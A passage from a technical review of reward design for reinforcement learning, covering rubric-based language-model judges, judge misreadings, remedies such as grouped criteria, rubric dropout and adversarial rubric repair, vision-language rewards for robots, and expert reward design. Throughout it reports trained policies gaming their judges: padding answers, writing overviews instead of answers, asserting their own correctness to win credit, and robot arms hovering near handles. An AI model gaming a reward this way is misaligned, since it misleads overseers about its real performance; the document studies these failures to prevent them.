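The judge was clearly more useful with a rubric than without one, but showing it a reference answer instead gave most of the same improvement. Rubrics written by a model did about as well as those written by physicians, provided the model could see reference answers. The weights mattered little, and in a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

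In the main experiments, the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the trained model learning what this judge accepts. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, mostly avoids this problem. On that test, the best rubric method beat the judge without a rubric by a smaller margin, a relative 7%.

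*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) covers everyday requests instead of medicine. To write a checklist for a request, the researchers collected answers of varying quality from small models. A larger model then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. The judge scored every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. For items that language models often get wrong, such as "does the response contain the letter R at least three times?", they also included the result of a short program in the average.

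They used the scores to pick the better of two answers and trained directly on these pairs, without GRPO. The baselines include two reward models and the same judge without a checklist. IFEval and InFoBench both test how well a model follows detailed instructions:

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Reward model Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 |
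| Reward model ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks in the paper, though Skywork did much better than they did on AlpacaEval. The comparison that uses the same judge is the most informative, since only the checklist differs.

Under early versions of the checklists, some models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, and no item penalized this. The researchers then added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, requiring the response to address the request directly, without excess material, and in a suitable tone.

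### What happens under a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy that earns more rubric reward really gets better. Their paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, comes from Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts. Within each subject, the two runs differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs much more to run.

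A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not affect training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's comes from how the models applied the criteria.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met on 300 test prompts. They counted a new mark as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each mark by its criterion's weight in the rubric.

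| Subject and judge | Judge's agreement with the panel | New credit that was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

These percentages are shares of the new credit, so they don't mean that 65% of everything the judge accepted was wrong. They show that by the end, most of what the policy was learning under the weak judge only looked like progress. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine.

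Results were similar on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1. The original model scored 21.4%. Training with the weak judge raised the score to a peak of 29.3% after 200 steps, but it fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still 31.6% at step 450.

The panel is an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with marks from medical and science experts, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one about 75. Since the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes. The rise under the weak judge is much harder to attribute to those mistakes.

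#### Three ways to misread a criterion

The study collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had a language model sort them by the type of error. The bicarbonate question can illustrate all three:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires a dose and a time period, and the judge accepts an answer that gives only the dose.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The answer advises caution, and the judge assumes that it has explained the danger of correcting too quickly.
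- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The answer discusses bicarbonate treatment in general, and the judge accepts this as the specific recommendation.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Training didn't change the proportions much either.

Researchers have since found similar errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives high marks for empty assurances or general safety advice when the required content is missing. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), policies learned to claim that their answers were correct, and the judge could give such answers high scores. The researchers regraded the suspicious answers with instructions to ignore these claims and quote the supporting text for each criterion met. Generous marks also leave GRPO with little to compare. At one late stage of training, all eight answers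 got full rubric credit for 41.2% of prompts.

#### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running three large models at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a lighter way to tell when training had stopped helping. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same policy would be to write that answer without the rubric. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy has learned to do what the rubric requires without being shown it. In all four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or more and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. The weak judge's scores never indicated that training should stop.

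In the same experiment, the policy learned little. The panel gave the original model 0.75 when its prompt included the medical rubrics. The policy trained under the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubrics in its prompt.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Better judging fixed only part of the problem. For the medical policy that had trained under the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

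| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. They covered more of the required points but also made more false claims.

The contents of the rubrics may explain this. About 90.2% of their weight was on things an answer should include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% on things it should avoid. A rubric writer can list the five symptoms an answer should mention, but not every false statement it might make. Training raised the share of criteria the model met for things to include from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is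 on things to avoid, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. That fits the explanation, but the study didn't test it by retraining a model with a better-balanced rubric.

The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. They were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it probably increased their preference for the original model.

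### The case against adding criteria up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributed much of it to the reward formula. When the reward is a weighted sum, an answer that fails the most important criterion can recover the lost points on other criteria, just as the hasty policy made up for wrong answers with tags and brevity.

In the paper's main example, an answer to someone who needs an ambulance contains 2,165 characters of other material before the advice to call 911. In another case, a user writes only "My baby has a fever", and the trained policy replies with about 10,900 characters. The reply fails both criteria that physicians wrote for this case, one of which is that the referral to a doctor must not be buried in a long text.

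A reminder to drink enough water can earn as much reward as the right decision about urgency, and is far easier for a model to produce. The researchers tested this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point. An answer could therefore score higher by dropping its most important advice and adding a medical term.

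#### Grouping by stage of the protocol

Their method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. In an emergency, these are ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = total weight of the groups met in full / total weight of all groups

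Suppose the dose and the explanation in the bicarbonate example form one group, with a weight of 9, and the calculation forms another. Answer B, which never states a dose, then drops from 0.64 to 0.36, while answer C stays at 0.64.

Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the expected reward. Suppose the policy gives the explanation 90% of the time and the right dose 20% of the time, independently. Under the plain sum, the weights are 5 for the dose and 4 for the explanation, so an extra percentage point on the dose raises the expected reward 1.25 times as much as one on the explanation. With grouping, the ratio is 4.5, because adding the explanation increases the reward only in the 20% of answers that have the right dose, while correcting the dose increases it in the 90% that have the explanation.

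Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. Neither the formula nor the original rubric includes this clause.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured two scores. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on, which concern whether the answer gets the main decision right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both:

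| Medical training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost on appropriateness, so adding up the scores caused part of the loss. Shorter answers alone recovered almost nothing. But on appropriateness, ProRubric did no better than the single overall score that Gunjal and colleagues tried in 2025. Its advantage was clearer in science, where it recovered 7.5 points and the simpler regroupings recovered at most 3.2.

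The formula can't explain the whole loss in appropriateness. In the last row there is only one group, so an answer can't make up for one failure with another success, yet appropriateness stayed 17 points below the original model's. The rest of the loss must have another cause, probably misreading by the judge, gaps in the rubric, or both, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation still seems necessary alongside the formula.

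Supervised fine-tuning on the example answers supplied with the training data did surprisingly well, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on coverage. However, the fine-tuned model's score on MedQA, a medical exam, fell from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric's stayed at 65.1.

The harm also depends on the subject. Adding up the criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The two judges without a rubric agreed that the trained models wrote better. In science, however, one preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so judgments made without a rubric aren't necessarily correct.

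### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula and the criteria but ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. If a policy learns that opening with a bulleted summary always satisfies "well organized", it can use this trick on every prompt. With dropout, the trick sometimes earns no reward because that criterion is ignored.

Dropout removes the same criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare them, and it always leaves at least three criteria. The judge already grades the full rubric in one call, so dropout needs no extra judge calls. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout doesn't change which answers score higher on average over many steps. It only adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

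The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to new questions every 20 steps. These are the stronger judge's scores for policies with 8 billion parameters:

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
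| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the peaks, so its main benefit is slowing the policy's decline afterwards. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who could have a strong judge check the policy regularly could stop training at the peak and do about as well without dropout. Each row comes from one training run, though dropout also helped with smaller models in nearly every case.

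In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. The opposite method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, also did worse than the ordinary rubric, scoring 27.0 against 28.2 in medicine.

Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random dropping. If two criteria test nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores further at every model size.

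### Attacking the rubric before training

Random dropout can't add missing criteria. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for them before training starts. In their simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

Their method, RubricArmor, uses several language-model agents to find such answers and repair the rubric:

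1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The usual judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The usual judge marks the answer again to confirm that it now loses points, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are intact.

The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds but stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. It can also clarify vague criteria, such as one that accepts any definition of a mathematical term, so the judge is less likely to misread them.

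The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Rubrics from a single prompt to a language model gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual answer. On the four sets from the JudgeBench benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so the gain there doesn't come from longer lists.

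They then trained three small models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 everyday requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9% to 33.6%. The rate was 30.2% with single-prompt rubrics and 31.9% with the earlier method that did best on the other tests. The judge in these comparisons didn't use the training rubrics, so the gains aren't just higher scores on the training criteria.

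RubricArmor needs many model calls for each prompt, while dropout adds almost no computation. RubricArmor also depends on the attacker producing the right defects and the judge identifying them, and a mistaken judge can introduce a bad criterion. Since it repairs the rubric before training, it can't correct for tricks the policy learns later. Dropout works during training and doesn't require anyone to identify the trick, but it can't catch an error that no criterion covers, such as placing Paris in Asia. The two methods could be combined, since RubricArmor fills gaps in the rubric and dropout reduces the reward for exploiting a misreading.

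## Vision-language models as judges of what an agent does

A vision-language model that judges a robot usually has only camera images, whereas a model that grades a written answer has the full text. An image of a gripper beside a door handle, for example, may not show whether the gripper is holding the handle. Designers still use these judges because a sentence like "a humanoid robot kneeling" is much easier to write than a formula for the angle of every joint.

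### Pictures and sentences in one space

The simplest method uses CLIP, a pair of networks that many rewards for generated images also use. CLIP's developers trained both networks on captioned pictures so that the vectors for a picture and its own caption point in more similar directions than the vectors for a mismatched picture and caption.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this comparison as a reward. ("Zero-shot" means that CLIP gets no training on the task.) The simulator draws a picture of the robot at each step, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

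reward = (t · p) / (‖t‖ × ‖p‖)

where t is the sentence's vector and p is the picture's. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The picture's vector also reflects things that have nothing to do with kneeling, such as the floor and the background. An optional correction adds a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal, here "a humanoid robot". The line from the baseline's vector to the goal's vector should then represent the kneeling itself. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the gap between picture and goal has a part a along this line and a part c at right angles to it. The corrected reward works out as

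1 − ½ × (a² + (1 − α)² × c²)

At α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine, and at α = 1 it ignores everything off the line. Here are two pictures with invented distances:

| Picture | a | c | Reward at α = 0 | Reward at α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kneeling, odd background | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Standing, ordinary background | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Plain cosine similarity gives the standing robot the higher score, and the correction reverses the order. Values of α between 0 and 1 mostly worked best, possibly because the line leaves out something relevant.

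### Teaching a humanoid to kneel

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, with one sentence for each and no baseline correction. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time:

- Kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits: 100%
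- Hands on hips: 64%
- Standing on one leg and crossing the arms: 0%

The robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. Crossed arms and hands on hips look a lot like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP couldn't tell the difference.

The look of the simulation also mattered. With the default colours and camera, kneeling succeeded in only 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%.

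The largest of four CLIP models succeeded every time in teaching the robot to kneel, while the other three never did. Yet the match between the reward and human labels had improved smoothly with model size, so nobody could have used it to predict the size at which training would start to work. In *VLM-RM*, a summary of the same research, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) add that some behaviour with smaller CLIP models looked like reward hacking and disappeared with larger ones. That is encouraging, but these tasks are poses, where a single picture can show whether the robot has succeeded.

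### What a similarity score misses

Most tasks require several actions in a certain order. Suppose a simplified encoder's vector for "pick up the tool, then fix the machine" is the average of the vectors for the two halves, and those two vectors are perpendicular. An agent that only picks up the tool gets a similarity of cos 45°, or 0.71. An agent that does both, in either order, gets 1.

Real encoders are more complicated but make similar mistakes. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took attempts that matched their instructions and made them stop matching by reversing the attempt, putting "do not" in front of the instruction, swapping the order of two tasks or cutting one off. The similarity scores stayed high. A negated instruction still contains all the words of the original, just as "take the red pill" shares most of its words with "take the blue pill".

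Partial credit can give an agent a higher return for failing than for succeeding. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.71 at every step while it holds the tool, and fixing the machine gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. With γ = 0.99, standing still with the tool forever gives a return of 0.71 / (1 − 0.99) = 71. This isn't a problem for a robot whose task is to kneel, because the designer wants it to stay where it is.

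Contact is hard to judge for a different reason. A gripper that touches a handle looks almost the same as one that stops just short. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm with a similarity reward. When the task was to close a window, the arm moved its gripper near the window but never touched the handle. When the task was to open a door, it moved the gripper straight to where it would be once the door was open, again without touching the handle.

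### False rewards and missing rewards

Huang and colleagues studied how these errors affect training in three environments where the ordinary reward is very sparse: Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft; the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge; and a long navigation task in Minigrid, a simple grid world. The agents followed an expert's instructions one at a time and earned extra reward for matching the current one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent was supposed to fetch a key and leave the room, but it also earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

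To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers built an artificial judge that knew the true subgoals. One version failed to reward some of them. The other rewarded them all but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering part of the map. The false rewards lowered the agents' scores more than the missing ones did. A missing reward leaves the agent exploring, as it would without a judge, while a false one draws it to a wrong location and may force it to find its way back. The comparison is rough because leaving out rewards for 10% of the subgoals and adding false rewards to 10% of a map don't produce the same number of errors.

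Their remedy, BiMI, pays only once per instruction, and only if the similarity passes a strict threshold set from known matches. It also pays less if the judge has been reporting success too often:

reward = 1 − f above the threshold, and 0 below it

where f is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the judge counted the instruction as fulfilled. If the judge detects "climbing the ladder" in 80% of all steps, doing so earns only 0.2.

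The table shows scores for a judge called Pixl2R, which looks at the current frame. DEIR is a reward for seeing new things and involves no judge:

| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | **19.7** |
| Judge | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Judge with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Judge and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
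| Judge with BiMI, and DEIR | **0.267** | **57.7** | 11.0 |

Without BiMI, the agent did worse with the judge's rewards than with no extra reward in all three environments. BiMI tripled the agent's score with the judge in Minigrid, but comparing DEIR alone with DEIR plus the BiMI-corrected judge is more useful. Adding this judge to DEIR helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge and hardly at all in Minigrid, and it made the agent do much worse in Crafter. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their long tasks with sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm of false rewards, and that rewarding partial success can sometimes help exploration.

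### Correcting the judge or asking it to compare

FuRL corrects the judge during training, using a sparse reward of 1 when the task succeeds. The policy's reward is this success signal plus 0.05 times the similarity score. The vision-language model itself stays fixed, and two small networks adjust its vectors for pictures and sentences:

1. Before the first success, they learn to score pictures higher the more they resemble a picture of the goal.
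2. After it, they learn to score pictures from successful attempts above those from failed ones, and later pictures in a successful attempt above earlier ones.

The second step needs a success, which a policy stuck beside a door handle will never supply. FuRL therefore trains another policy on the success signal alone and lets the two take turns controlling the arm. These are average success rates on ten simulated tasks from Meta-World:

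| Training | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Similarity only | 0% |
| Success signal only | 37% |
| Both, without correction | 28% |
| Both, with two policies taking turns | 54% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Adding an uncorrected judge was worse than having none, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Much of FuRL's gain came from taking turns, which improves exploration rather than the judge. No method ever succeeded at inserting a peg or at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere.

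RL-VLM-F (2024) learns a score from a vision-language model's choices between pairs of images instead of using similarity scores. Müller and Kudenko's VLM-PBRS learns its score the same way but uses it as a potential, whereas RL-VLM-F uses it directly as the reward. Training the score requires no success signal, so RL-VLM-F can handle tasks without one, where FuRL could not correct the judge. But RL-VLM-F doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors either, and in Müller and Kudenko's tests these errors hurt it more than they hurt VLM-PBRS.

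### RoboReward

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about a video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models can grade real robots. They first compared learned rewards in simulation. A judge that graded progress led to faster learning than one that reported only success or failure, and five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale. They therefore used five grades, from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (a final state that meets every requirement).

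Public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, which can't teach a judge to recognize failure. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from existing videos. One method was to pair a video with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. They added videos from RoboArena, where people had graded robots' natural successes and failures, and trained two models on 45,072 examples in total.

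The test set has 2,831 examples with grades that people had checked. The table shows how far each model's grade was from the correct one on average, for five of the 22 models tested:

| Model | Whole test | RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

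If the five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2, so even the best models are far from precise.

Training on artificial failures cut the smaller RoboReward model's error on the whole test from 1.45 to 0.85, but its error on RoboArena stayed within 0.01 of 0.80. Lee and colleagues conclude that artificial failures prepare the model for more kinds of robots and scenes, since RoboArena uses only one type of robot. But the rest of the test contains only demonstrations and artificial failures made by the same two methods as those in training, so the result doesn't show that artificial failures help a judge recognize natural ones.

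The researchers also used the judges to train a real robot arm, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, the gap between 80% and 90% is only two attempts, but RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task is much harder to attribute to chance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, made mistakes that a person would notice immediately. It gave 5 out of 5 when the drawer stayed closed, 2 out of 5 when the robot had opened it, and 5 out of 5 when the monkey was still hovering above the towel.

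*D&A* (2026) tries to prevent such errors by having the model describe what happened before it grades the attempt against a rubric. The method needs no training and performs as well as or better than specially trained judges. But the description can still be wrong. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the video of the closed drawer, it reported that the gripper's fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box along.

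### The World Potential Model

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) applies the idea of grading progress to agents that carry out long tasks in ALFWorld, a household simulation, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. The judge reads a record of what the agent has seen and done. On average, seven pretrained models correctly identified which of two records showed more progress 92.5% of the time. Placing a single record on a list of milestones was harder, with an average accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing.

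For training, a language model first turns one successful expert attempt into milestones with values between 0 and 1. In one example, seeing the cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. The judge finds the last milestone the agent has reached, and its value is the potential Φ. Each step then earns γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), and a completed task earns 10. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs:

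| Policy | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: with milestones | ScienceWorld: GRPO | ScienceWorld: with milestones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

Each step uses the formula from the shaping theorem, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. The shaping term uses γ = 0.99, while the return discounts each later step by a factor of 0.94, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues chose this mismatch because it favours agents that make progress early and don't undo it.

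The change also rewards an agent slightly for staying at a late milestone. Measured from the start of a 30-action attempt, the milestone terms can add at most about 0.9 to the return, while completing the task on the last action adds about 1.7. Unlike the prediction reward that made Wang's agents collapse on ALFWorld, the milestones raised the success rate, perhaps because reaching one usually requires doing part of the task.

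The method needs an expert attempt for every training task. It also needs an environment that reports in words events such as the agent picking up a cup. Two of the seven judges were language models that can't process images, and they did about as well as the larger vision-language models. A real kitchen wouldn't provide these reports, so something would first have to detect that the robot is holding the cup.

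### What a judge needs besides pictures

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how well 13 models can judge from pictures whether a robot's attempt succeeded. It uses 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, with mostly natural failures. The score averages a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. RoboReward scored 0.62, below a general-purpose model of the same size at 0.69, so its lead on its own benchmark didn't carry over to this one.

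The models' accuracy depended more on the type of evidence than on the type of robot. The models were nearly always right when an object's movement showed whether the attempt had worked. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", which Huang and colleagues consider the more harmful error. More reasoning didn't help, but cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by about 2 percentage points.

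Neither RoboReward nor FailBench tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may interpret images better. But if a peg stops a millimetre short of its socket and the camera can't resolve the gap, a better model won't help. The designer has to supply the missing information in another form:

| Success depends on | What a picture may not show | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact or grip | Whether the fingers are holding the handle | Force at the fingertips, or how far the gripper has closed |
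| Depth | Whether the gripper is around the object or in front of it | A second camera or a depth sensor |
| The order of actions | What happened before the final state | The whole video, or a log of actions with times |
| Something not happening | A collision between two frames | A continuous record of forces |
| Something out of sight | What is inside a closed cupboard | The simulator's own data, or a step in which the robot opens the cupboard |

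None of the studies here gave a judge readings of force or touch, so how well a vision-language model would use them is untested. It may not have to, because a program can look up whether two objects are touching in a simulator, or check whether the force exceeds a threshold on a real robot. The designer could use such a rule for contact and leave the rest to the judge, for instance by withholding the reward for an open drawer unless the gripper had hold of the handle. A robot that only has to push a toy across a table probably doesn't need force or touch sensors if the camera has a clear view.

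## How experts design rewards by trial and error

Somebody has to decide that an open drawer earns nothing unless the gripper had hold of the handle. Few designers can work out every such rule in advance, so they write a reward, watch what the policy learns and then change the reward. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, breaks the process into four steps:

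1. Write down a candidate task, including a reward function.
2. Choose a learning algorithm.
3. Train a policy.
4. If the policy doesn't behave as intended, change the task, especially the reward, and train again.

According to the slides, the field has no best practices for designing rewards yet. One reason may be that many researchers never have to design one. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research uses benchmarks that come with a reward, although in practical applications the choice of reward can determine whether a project succeeds.

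### What the designer has to know

The reward is usually a weighted sum of measurable terms. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use self-driving cars to show how much a designer must know about the task to write a reward.

Even choosing what to measure takes some thought. The share of the route a car has covered is an obvious measure of progress, but it can give very different taxi services the same score. A service that always drops its passengers halfway averages 50%, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

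The designer then chooses weights to set the trade-offs, which is hard when travel time, fuel and injuries are measured in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money. Governments already do this for small risks of death, and the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

The designer also has to decide what counts as failure. A crash does, but late braking can frighten a passenger even if the car stops safely. Without a term for the passenger's experience, that ride gets a perfect score. The designer can discover the missing term by watching the trained policy, but only if they know to look for it.

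Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% of them had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then tested how well this works.

### Rating moments instead of adding them up

They used Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty creature, which can't eat while it is thirsty. Each attempt lasted 200 steps in a grid of 16 or 36 squares, and the task metric was the number of steps without hunger. A reward function was again four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

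Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. All had experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. The reward was supposed to work wherever food and water were placed in a grid. The first 12 people struggled with a large grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a smaller one.

The right policy was optimal under 83% of the final reward functions when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

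Most of the experts (83%) had rated how good each state was, and Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the failures. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst:

| State | Task metric | Participant's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

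As a rating of single moments, this is understandable, because a creature that is hungry but not thirsty can go and eat. But the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the small grid. The creature walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps until thirst returns, and walks back hungry and thirsty. It could also spend those 28 steps drinking:

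| Behaviour over 28 steps | Participant's reward | Steps without hunger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch food and return | 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 = 3.7 | 10 |
| Stay at the water | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 | 0 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water forever. This calculation ignores discounting and the chance of getting thirsty on the way, which would make the trip even less attractive. If the food were only three steps away, the trip would earn 7.9 over 16 steps and drinking would earn 4.8, so a designer who tested only easy layouts could miss the problem. With the task metric as the reward, the trip earns 10 and drinking earns nothing.

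Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this didn't always help. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but still gave that state a reward of 0.5, and the reward function failed when the corners were opposite. Another explained one of the four numbers by saying, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

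### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

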